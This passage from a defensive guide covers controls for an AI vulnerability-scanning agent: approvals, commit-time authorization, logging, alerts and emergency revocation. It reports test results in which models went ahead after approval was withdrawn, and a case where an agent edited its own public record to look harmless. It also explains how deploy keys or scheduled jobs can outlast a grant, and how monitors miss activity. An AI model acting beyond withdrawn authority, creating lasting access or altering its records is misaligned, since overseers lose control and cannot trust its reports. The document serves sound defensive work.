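If scans regularly run out of time, the company should plan for five hours per scan. That would raise the yearly total from 208 hours to 260, still only 3% of the year. A longer fixed limit is better than letting the agent extend each scan, because a manipulated agent could always find a reason to continue.

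### Temporary elevation

Sometimes an agent needs *temporary elevation*, a short-lived addition to its ordinary permissions. Suppose it has found a serious flaw, but whether outsiders can reach the flaw depends on a production setting that is missing from the exported copy. The company could let the agent read that setting once.

Microsoft recommends extra approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting or exporting data or changing privileges. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to revoke elevated access once a task is complete.

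In this example, the agent would send the broker a request naming the setting and the finding that depends on it. Ana would approve or refuse the request. If she approved, the broker would obtain an AWS session that can read only that setting, fetch the value, return it to the agent, and discard the credentials. Because the agent would never hold the credentials, Ana's approval would cover only that request. AWS sessions last at least 15 minutes, so an agent that held the credentials itself could keep using them long after a check that takes a few seconds.

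Approvals need time limits too. If Ana does not answer within, say, 30 minutes, the broker should refuse the request and the harness should mark the finding as unconfirmed. If she approves the request but the agent does not act, her approval should expire. Otherwise, the agent could collect unused approvals and act on them after the reasons for them no longer apply.

### Approval by habit

A person who receives many requests may start to approve them without reading them. The share of bad requests that people approve would be better evidence of this than the overall approval rate, which one coding-agent vendor reported as 93%. Users who judged every request correctly would also approve 93% of them if 93% were reasonable.

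The number of requests is a better reason for concern. At the rate of Cloudflare's wishlist, the three payments repositories would produce about 600 requests. At 30 seconds each, Ana would need five hours to review them, which is longer than the scan. Many would not concern permissions, but nobody could give each of hundreds of interruptions the attention they would give a single one.

An "always allow" option removes the interruptions by making one approval permanent, but that approval may cover more than the user realised. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists published security flaws of this kind in agent products. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on a user's computer, let users choose "Allow Always" for one exact command. It then accepted the same program with different arguments, the extra instructions that determine what a program does. The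 coding tool Cursor left some of a command's arguments off its approval screen, so even a careful reader could not tell what would run. The vendors have fixed both flaws.

If policy covers the routine requests, the few that reach Ana will be unusual enough for her to read. Each request should show the complete action, the exact resource and the time limit, and "always allow" should not be an option. If Ana keeps approving the same request, she can add it to the grant at her next review of the agent's access, when she has time to consider how far the permission should extend.

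### Approvals that change before the agent acts

An approval can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. An agent may read an approval, then spend several minutes preparing a change before sending it. If the owner withdraws the approval during that time, the receiving service may still accept the change. Checking that the file is unchanged would not reveal the withdrawal, because only the approval is different.

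Santos-Grueiro found 17 patched flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code that involved such approvals. In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the sample does not show how common the problem is across the industry.

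The proposed remedy is *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes a change permanent has to check the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as the change, so that nothing can happen between the two. It requires five things:

1. The approval is still in force and covers this exact action.
2. The facts on which it depended are still true, such as the version of the file.
3. Any earlier steps it required are complete.
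4. The request matches the approved action in every detail.
5. Nobody has cancelled the task or the part of it that led to this request.

All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana approves version 7 of a patch. A colleague edits it into version 8, and the security lead approves that version but then withdraws the approval. A program could check separately for an approval that is still in force and for one that names the current version. Ana's approval would pass the first check and the security lead's would pass the second, so the program would apply version 8 even though nobody currently approves it. Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, rejects this combination but accepts the change if another approval is complete and current.

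When one service holds the approval and another holds the file, they cannot easily check the approval and change the file in one step. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation that works once, for one exact action, and expires quickly. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval in the meantime, the reservation can still work until it expires.

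A shorter reservation limits this gap but may expire before legitimate work finishes. In one test, 16 programs changing different items sent requests at once to services on separate cloud machines. About 97% of the requests finished with a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished with a 300-millisecond limit. When the programs all tried to change the same item, only one of every 16 succeeded, because its change made the other reservations out of date.

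### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice on their own that they have lost permission. Five models worked on 18 simulated tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agents received either no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task without authority when no protection was in place.

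| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused many requests under its cybersecurity rules. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change, so finishing the task was always a violation. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

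The three stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice. Requiring them to consult a tool instead was much less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol consulted the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. If Ana withdraws part of a grant during a scan, the harness should notify the agents immediately. It must also block any action the grant no longer allows, because she might withdraw the grant after an agent has made its last check.

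Some software, such as the widely used agent framework LangChain, pauses for a person's approval and then carries out the approved action without returning to the model, so the model can't check whether the action is still authorized. Santos-Grueiro altered the conditions during this pause in 23 runs. LangChain carried out all 28 pending changes without valid authority, while the protected version blocked all 28.

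An agent can continue its task after being refused permission for one step. In another test, agents fixed bugs in a programming library and then tried to publish the fixed version to production, although the owner had silently withdrawn permission. Without a check on the approval, the three stronger models published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, none did, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published to a separately approved staging area, as its instructions allowed. All the code passed its tests, including the code published without permission, so a company that looked only at test results would have missed the violation.

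### What the check cannot guarantee

The protected services made no unauthorized changes in these experiments. In the 18-task test, however, protected runs could not fail, because the service and the program that scored it applied the same rule. The results show that the mechanism enforces the rules it receives, but not that a company will write the right ones. If a policy leaves out an important fact, the service will accept an action that it should refuse. A policy can also be too strict. In some LangChain tests, the service refused a change because someone had edited an unrelated field in the same ticket.

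The check adds little delay, on average less than a millisecond to a process that takes about 50 milliseconds. Routing every protected change through a service that performs the check is harder. The invented company cannot add its own approval records to the step in which GitHub saves a branch, but its broker can check the grant just before forwarding a request. This leaves a small gap between the check and the change, which hardly matters for a pull request that Ana will review anyway. For a deployment or a deletion, the company could put a service it controls in front of the system and make sure the agent has no other route.

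The check also cannot take back information an agent has already disclosed, and it does not undo a permitted change when the permission ends.

### Keys and jobs that outlast the grant

An agent can use a time-limited grant to create access that outlasts it. For example, an agent with permission to change a repository's settings could add a deploy key at 10:30, during a valid scan. The grant might end at noon and the agent's token might expire soon after, but the key would keep working. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that these keys have no expiry date and stay active even if the person who created them is removed from the repository. A deploy key with write access can do as much as an organisation member with administrator rights.

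Revoking the original credential doesn't necessarily help either. GitHub notes that when an organisation's owner revokes a fine-grained personal token, any SSH keys created with it continue to work. The attackers who broke into the European Commission's cloud account used a stolen key to create another one.

A scheduled job can have the same effect without a permanent key. Suppose the fix proposer could edit workflow files, and a reviewer overlooked a new nightly job in one of its patches. Each night, GitHub would create a new token for the job and cancel it when the job ended, so the job could still use the repository months after the scan.

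Checking authority at the moment of the change would not prevent either problem if the grant allowed the agent to create keys or jobs, because the deploy key was authorised at 10:30. The company therefore has to treat creating new access as a separate permission. None of the four grants for the payments scan includes it. An owner can also turn off deploy keys for the whole organisation if no other system uses them.

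To catch mistakes, an ordinary program could list the keys, accounts, app installations and scheduled jobs connected to the payments service before and after each scan. The scan should leave only tickets, branches and pull requests, so any new key or job would need an explanation. If the company wants an agent to create something that grants access, such as a temporary test account, the broker should create it instead and set it to expire when the scan ends. If the platform offers no expiry, the broker should add the account to the list of things to remove and check that it has gone.

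## Monitoring an agent's access and withdrawing it

Access expires on schedule, but sometimes a company has to end it early. If the payments reader starts requesting payroll files at 10:42, Ana should not have to wait until the scan finishes at noon. She needs an alert she can trust and a way to cut off the agent's access everywhere. Both depend on good records of what the agent has done.

### What each record contains

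Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tools an agent used, but not who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was within the agent's scope. Microsoft and OpenAI each publish a list of details to record, and the lists largely agree. The table combines both lists in one record from the invented company, made when the reader followed a suspected flaw into the shared login library.

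| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday 5 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Who started the task | The scheduler, using the task record that Ana approved on 1 September |
| Agent identity | Payments scan, reader role, run 40 |
| Purpose | Weekly vulnerability scan; tracing suspected flaw 17 |
| Grant | Read the 3 payments repositories and those on Ana's list of shared code, 08:00 to 12:00 |
| Resource | The file that checks login sessions, in the shared login library |
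| Action | Read |
| Decision | Allowed by the policy service, because the library is on Ana's list |
| Result | The code host returned the file; nothing changed |
| Tracking number | 7F3A, which the harness and the broker also log |

If someone later asks why a payments agent opened a file outside the payments code, the log entry shows that Ana had approved the library in advance, the policy service applied her list, and the agent only read the file. Without the grant and decision fields, the entry would show only that a valid account had read something, and it would look the same if an administrator had opened all 400 repositories to the agent by mistake.

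The two parts of the purpose field deserve different levels of trust. "Weekly vulnerability scan" comes from the scheduler, but "tracing suspected flaw 17" is the agent's own explanation, which a manipulated agent could invent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend flagging cases where an agent's stated intentions don't match its behaviour. For example, an agent might claim to be tracing a login flaw while it opens a list of bank accounts.

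Several agents can also share responsibility for one mistake. The agencies describe a group of agents that make a mistake when approving a payment or updating a record together. Nobody can tell which part of the decision failed, because each agent made only a small part of it and the logs are fragmented. At the invented company, any agent that starts another should pass on the run number and add its own name, so that investigators can trace every action back to Ana's approval.

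### Keeping records out of the agent's control

An agent that can edit its records can mislead an investigation. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, an agent in the AI Security Institute's July tests edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, and considered adopting a new identity after human reviewers challenged its pull request. The firm advises organisations to consider whether agents need write access to systems that investigators may later use as evidence. This is another reason to let the ticket writer create tickets but not edit them.

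The joint guidance recommends isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, the system should hold the request until a person reviews it. In the payments scan, the broker and the policy service should write the records and send them to a store that allows new entries but not changes to old ones.

Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's replies looks like an audit trail but is useless for investigating an incident. OpenAI recommends combining several sources. The gateway that checks requests shows what the agent attempted and with what authority, the machine's logs show the software's state, and the harness can help explain why the agent acted.

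Comparing the broker's log with the code host's can also reveal a stolen token. Every request from the reader should pass through the broker, so if the code host logs a request that the broker never forwarded, someone has probably copied the token. If the harness downloads whole repositories at the start, the code host logs only the downloads, so the harness would have to record which files the agent opens afterwards.

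### Why legitimate scanning looks like an attack

When a testing agent requests a refund on another customer's order, it sends the same request a thief would. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the UK's NCSC describes vulnerability discovery as an offensive technique that defenders can also use.

Attackers and legitimate testers may even use the same software. ARTEX, PentAGI and several similar frameworks began as legitimate tools that used groups of agents to look for weaknesses, and criminals then adopted them for cheap automated attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks. The NCSC published advice about these frameworks on 24 November 2026.

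A security team could respond to the false alarms by telling its alerting system to ignore the scanning agent, but then anyone who took over the agent could act without raising an alert. Alerting systems can also raise too few alarms. In the AI Security Institute's staging exercise, a basic one flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity.

The NCSC encourages organisations to make an agent's activity easy for outsiders to identify, for example by adding identifying information to its outgoing messages. The invented company could label every request the tester sends to staging with the run number. An attacker can copy this label, so the alerting system should also check that the run is in progress and that the request came from the tester's machine.

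The November advice also recommends honeytokens, which are false credentials or similar bait placed where no legitimate user would go. The company could use them to monitor its own agent, but it would treat only an attempt to log in with one as cause for alarm, because a scanning agent is supposed to find passwords that developers have left in code. A honeytoken on the scanning machine might have given PocketOS early warning that an agent would use any token it found.

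### Alerts based on the grant

The company has already written down what its agent may do, so an ordinary program can raise an alert whenever the agent acts outside those permissions. This is easier than describing what an attack by the agent would look like.

| Event | Possible causes | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| The reader requests a repository outside its grant and the code host refuses | A trace that needs another library; a hidden instruction | Record the refusal; notify Ana if the repository has no connection to payments |
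| The reader opens a repository outside its grant | A token broader than Ana approved | Stop the scan and revoke its credentials |
| The reader tries to change anything | A faulty tool; a manipulated agent | Stop the scan and notify Ana |
| Someone uses a scan credential outside the four-hour window | Theft; a job that failed to stop | Revoke the credential |
| The tester tries to contact the internet or the production account | A program checking for updates; an attack | Block the connection and pause the tester |
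| The code host logs a request that the broker did not forward | A copied token | Stop the scan and revoke its credentials |

The first two events differ only in whether the attempt succeeded, but the second is much more serious. A refusal shows that the control worked, but if the reader opens a payroll file, it has failed, and the same mistake may affect other agents. OpenAI recommends giving responders enough information to tell the two events apart.

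The company should base these alerts on the access Ana approved, not on the token's permissions. If an administrator accidentally selects all 400 repositories for the token, the agent could open a payroll file without triggering an alert based on those permissions. An alert based on Ana's list would fire the first time the agent used the extra access.

Stopping a scan delays some findings, but it is less disruptive than most security responses. In the NCSC's September advice, Dave Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, argues that defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers because they risk breaking things. The NCSC wants defenders to identify and automate the lowest-risk actions. OpenAI similarly limits automatic responses to ones that people have approved in advance. Stopping a weekly scan is a good candidate for automation, as long as no other job uses the scan's credentials.

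### Alerts based on usual behaviour

A monitoring system can check an agent's actions against the access it was granted, or it can learn what the agent normally does and flag departures from that. The joint guidance allows either, recommending "rules or behavioural baselines" that trigger an alert or a pause.

Building a baseline for a scanning agent is hard because the agent runs only 52 times a year, follows different paths each time, and may behave differently after the company changes the model. Suppose the agents make 10,000 requests in a scan and the monitoring system wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Ana would get 10 false alarms per scan, or 520 a year, and would probably stop reading them closely. By contrast, a rule against using the credential on a Saturday produces no false alarms unless someone schedules a Saturday scan.

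Rules based on the access an agent has been granted don't detect misuse of that access. A manipulated agent with permission to read the payments code could collect passwords from it all morning without opening a forbidden file. A baseline of the agent's normal activity might flag it for opening five times as many settings files as usual. The agencies also list unusual or degraded performance as a possible sign of compromise, which rules about repositories would not detect.

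Baselines can miss an attacker who behaves normally. Running the malicious version of Trivy, for example, looked like an ordinary scan. The agencies warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss an impostor until something clearly abnormal happens.

For the payments scan, it therefore makes sense to stop the agent automatically when it breaks a rule, and to use a baseline only to choose what a person should review. A reader might wrongly dismiss the refund flaw without breaking a rule or making an unusual request, so catching that mistake reliably takes an independent check of the code.

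### Supervising a scan while it runs

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. In November, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still described the advice as interim.

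The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's three levels of supervision, in which people approve actions before they happen, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to work without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technical limits, with named people responsible for the agent. In the payments scan, Ana could watch the reader and approve the fix proposer's changes.

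The agency also recommends always running agents in a sandbox and denying network access by default. Agents might find a way out, so organisations should use several layers of isolation and check them regularly. Security teams should be able to examine an agent's activity as it happens and afterwards, using its transcripts, access logs and network traffic. Where possible, nobody should be able to alter those logs.

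Turner also reports a suggestion to run agents only during office hours at first, adding nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The invented company's Monday morning scan follows this advice. If the scan ran at 3 a.m., an alert would wait for hours unless someone was on call.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". He is clearly right about destructive actions, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Nobody can follow thousands of requests in real time, so supervising a scan mostly means responding to alerts. Alerts are useful against slower misuse, such as copying repositories one by one, but limits on the agent's access have to prevent fast misuse.

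The joint guidance's chapter on operating agents recommends monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and logging every change to its identity or privileges. It also recommends that several independent monitoring systems check the agent's reports against the system logs. It says the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies would require approval for actions where an error could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, resetting systems or sending data out of the network.

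The chapter also recommends that agents prove their identity again before every privileged action and that a central service check each request. Operators should regularly test whether an agent can get around its monitors and other safeguards.

The chapter contains nearly 40 recommendations and doesn't rank them. Some, such as giving each agent a trust score that falls when it behaves oddly, would be hard for a small company to design well. For a weekly scan, logs that the agent cannot change and a few alerts based on the access it was granted would be a better start.

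### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work that is already under way.

Suppose the broker issued the reader a one-hour token at 10:40, and a hidden instruction got the reader to reveal it. If Ana shuts down the harness at 10:42, a thief with the token can keep reading the payments code for another 58 minutes. If she revokes only the token, the thief loses access to the code host, but the reader still has the files it already opened. A program the tester started in the sandbox also keeps running, because it doesn't need a credential.

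In a full emergency stop, the company does both and then checks the result:

1. **Halt the run.** The company stops all four agents and any others they have started, and turns off the schedule so that the scan does not restart.
2. **Block new credentials.** The broker refuses every request from the scan, including renewals.
3. **Revoke live credentials.** The broker cancels each token it has issued, and administrators deal with any it cannot cancel.
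4. **Check for lasting changes.** Engineers look for new keys, accounts and scheduled jobs, as well as branches, tickets and test orders.
5. **Confirm that access has ended.** An ordinary program tries each old credential and checks that the service refuses it.

If the agent is misbehaving, the first two steps should happen almost together, or a harness that restarts could get a new token. If a thief has copied a token and the agent is working normally, the third step is the most urgent, because the thief can still use the token after the agent is halted.

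Stopping the run may take more than ending one process. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which can mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model. The company needs to cut both because a script the agent has already started can keep running after the agent loses the model and can't choose another step. The NCSC also recommends separating the agent's machine from its supporting systems and the model service where possible, which would let Ana isolate the agent without shutting down the logs.

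If a vendor runs the scanning agent, the company may not be able to stop it directly. The company would have to ask the vendor to stop the agent while removing the agent's access to company systems. Before buying such a product, the company should find out how quickly the vendor would respond on a weekend.

If someone steals the GitHub App's private key, the company has to replace the key and suspend the app, as well as block the broker.

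The broker can cancel GitHub tokens early, but only if it has kept a list of them. The company should assume that a copied AWS session will work until it expires, unless its engineers have tested a faster way to end it.

Engineers should begin the fourth step by checking what the agent changed, what is still active, and whether other agents share the same weakness. OpenAI recommends using similar questions to judge an incident's severity. The records also show what the agent read. If it opened a file containing a working password, someone has to replace that password, even if the agent changed nothing.

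The last step is easy to skip and can be the most important. Trivy's attackers returned because the team had missed some credentials. When the invented company tests an old token, it should confirm that the service rejected the token itself. A failed connection doesn't show that the token was revoked, because the token might still work when the network recovers.

OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority that the incident affects, so that useful work can continue. This is sensible if a company knows what went wrong. If Ana doesn't know, she should stop all four roles, because losing a scan matters less than leaving a manipulated agent running.

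### Practising the stop

The company should find out how long it takes to revoke an agent's access before it has to do so. Microsoft recommends testing revocation as carefully as any other feature, by disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and undoing its changes. It also warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation slow and incomplete. If the payroll agent used the same token as the payments agent, Ana might hesitate to cancel that token during a payroll run.

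In a drill, an engineer could start a scan in staging, copy one of its tokens to another machine, and use the token every few seconds while Ana runs the emergency stop. The real delay is the time from when she starts the stop to the last successful request. The engineer should repeat the test on the code host, the ticket system and the staging cloud account, since each may respond at a different speed.

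OpenAI suggests practising the response to a compromised tool and to an attempt to send out sensitive data. It also advises writing down who responds, how they stop the agent, and what has to happen before it resumes. More than one person should be able to stop the agent, so that the company is still protected when one of them is away. In earlier guidance, the NCSC called for incident plans that cover misuse and loss of control as well as ordinary failures, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

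### What detailed logs expose

A complete transcript of the payments scan contains much of the payments code, any password the agent came across, and every flaw it found. An attacker who copied a year of transcripts would get the results of 52 scans, including flaws that developers have not yet fixed.

The joint guidance recommends monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, but OpenAI recommends keeping the details of each decision while minimising or redacting sensitive content, partly because prompts and other context can create privacy obligations. At the invented company, the agent might read a customer's complaint in a ticket, and the complaint could then appear in the transcript.

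Investigators sometimes need the text an agent read, because without it they can't tell whether a hidden instruction caused a strange request. Anthropic had to review records of past tests to discover that its models had reached real organisations.

The company can keep two sets of logs. The first would hold short records like the one for the login library, without file contents. If a scan produces 10,000 records of one kilobyte each, a year's worth takes about half a gigabyte, so the company can easily keep them for a year or more. Keeping them that long is useful because some attacks develop slowly. The attackers in the Drift case had access to Salesloft's GitHub account in March but did not use the stolen tokens until August.

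The second set would hold full transcripts. The company could encrypt them, restrict access to two or three people, and delete them after perhaps 60 days unless an investigation needs them. Transcripts are also much larger and harder to search. The agencies note that long chains of reasoning produce large logs, which are often repetitive and loosely structured.

When an agent reads code, the transcript often has to record only the file's name and version, because the code host keeps old versions. But someone can edit or delete a ticket comment after the agent has read it, so the harness should save the text of any ticket the agent opens.

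If a password gets into a log that nobody can change, the company can't remove it until the log expires. The harness should search each entry for secrets before saving it, but these searches miss passwords that look like ordinary words. When someone finds a password in a log, the safest response is to replace the password itself.

A company may also want an AI agent to review the logs, since few people would read them all. OpenAI warns that this can leak data. The reviewing agent would also read any hidden instructions that the first agent encountered, so the same attack could work on it while it has access to every scan's findings. It should start with the short records, have no internet access, and open only the transcripts that a person selects.
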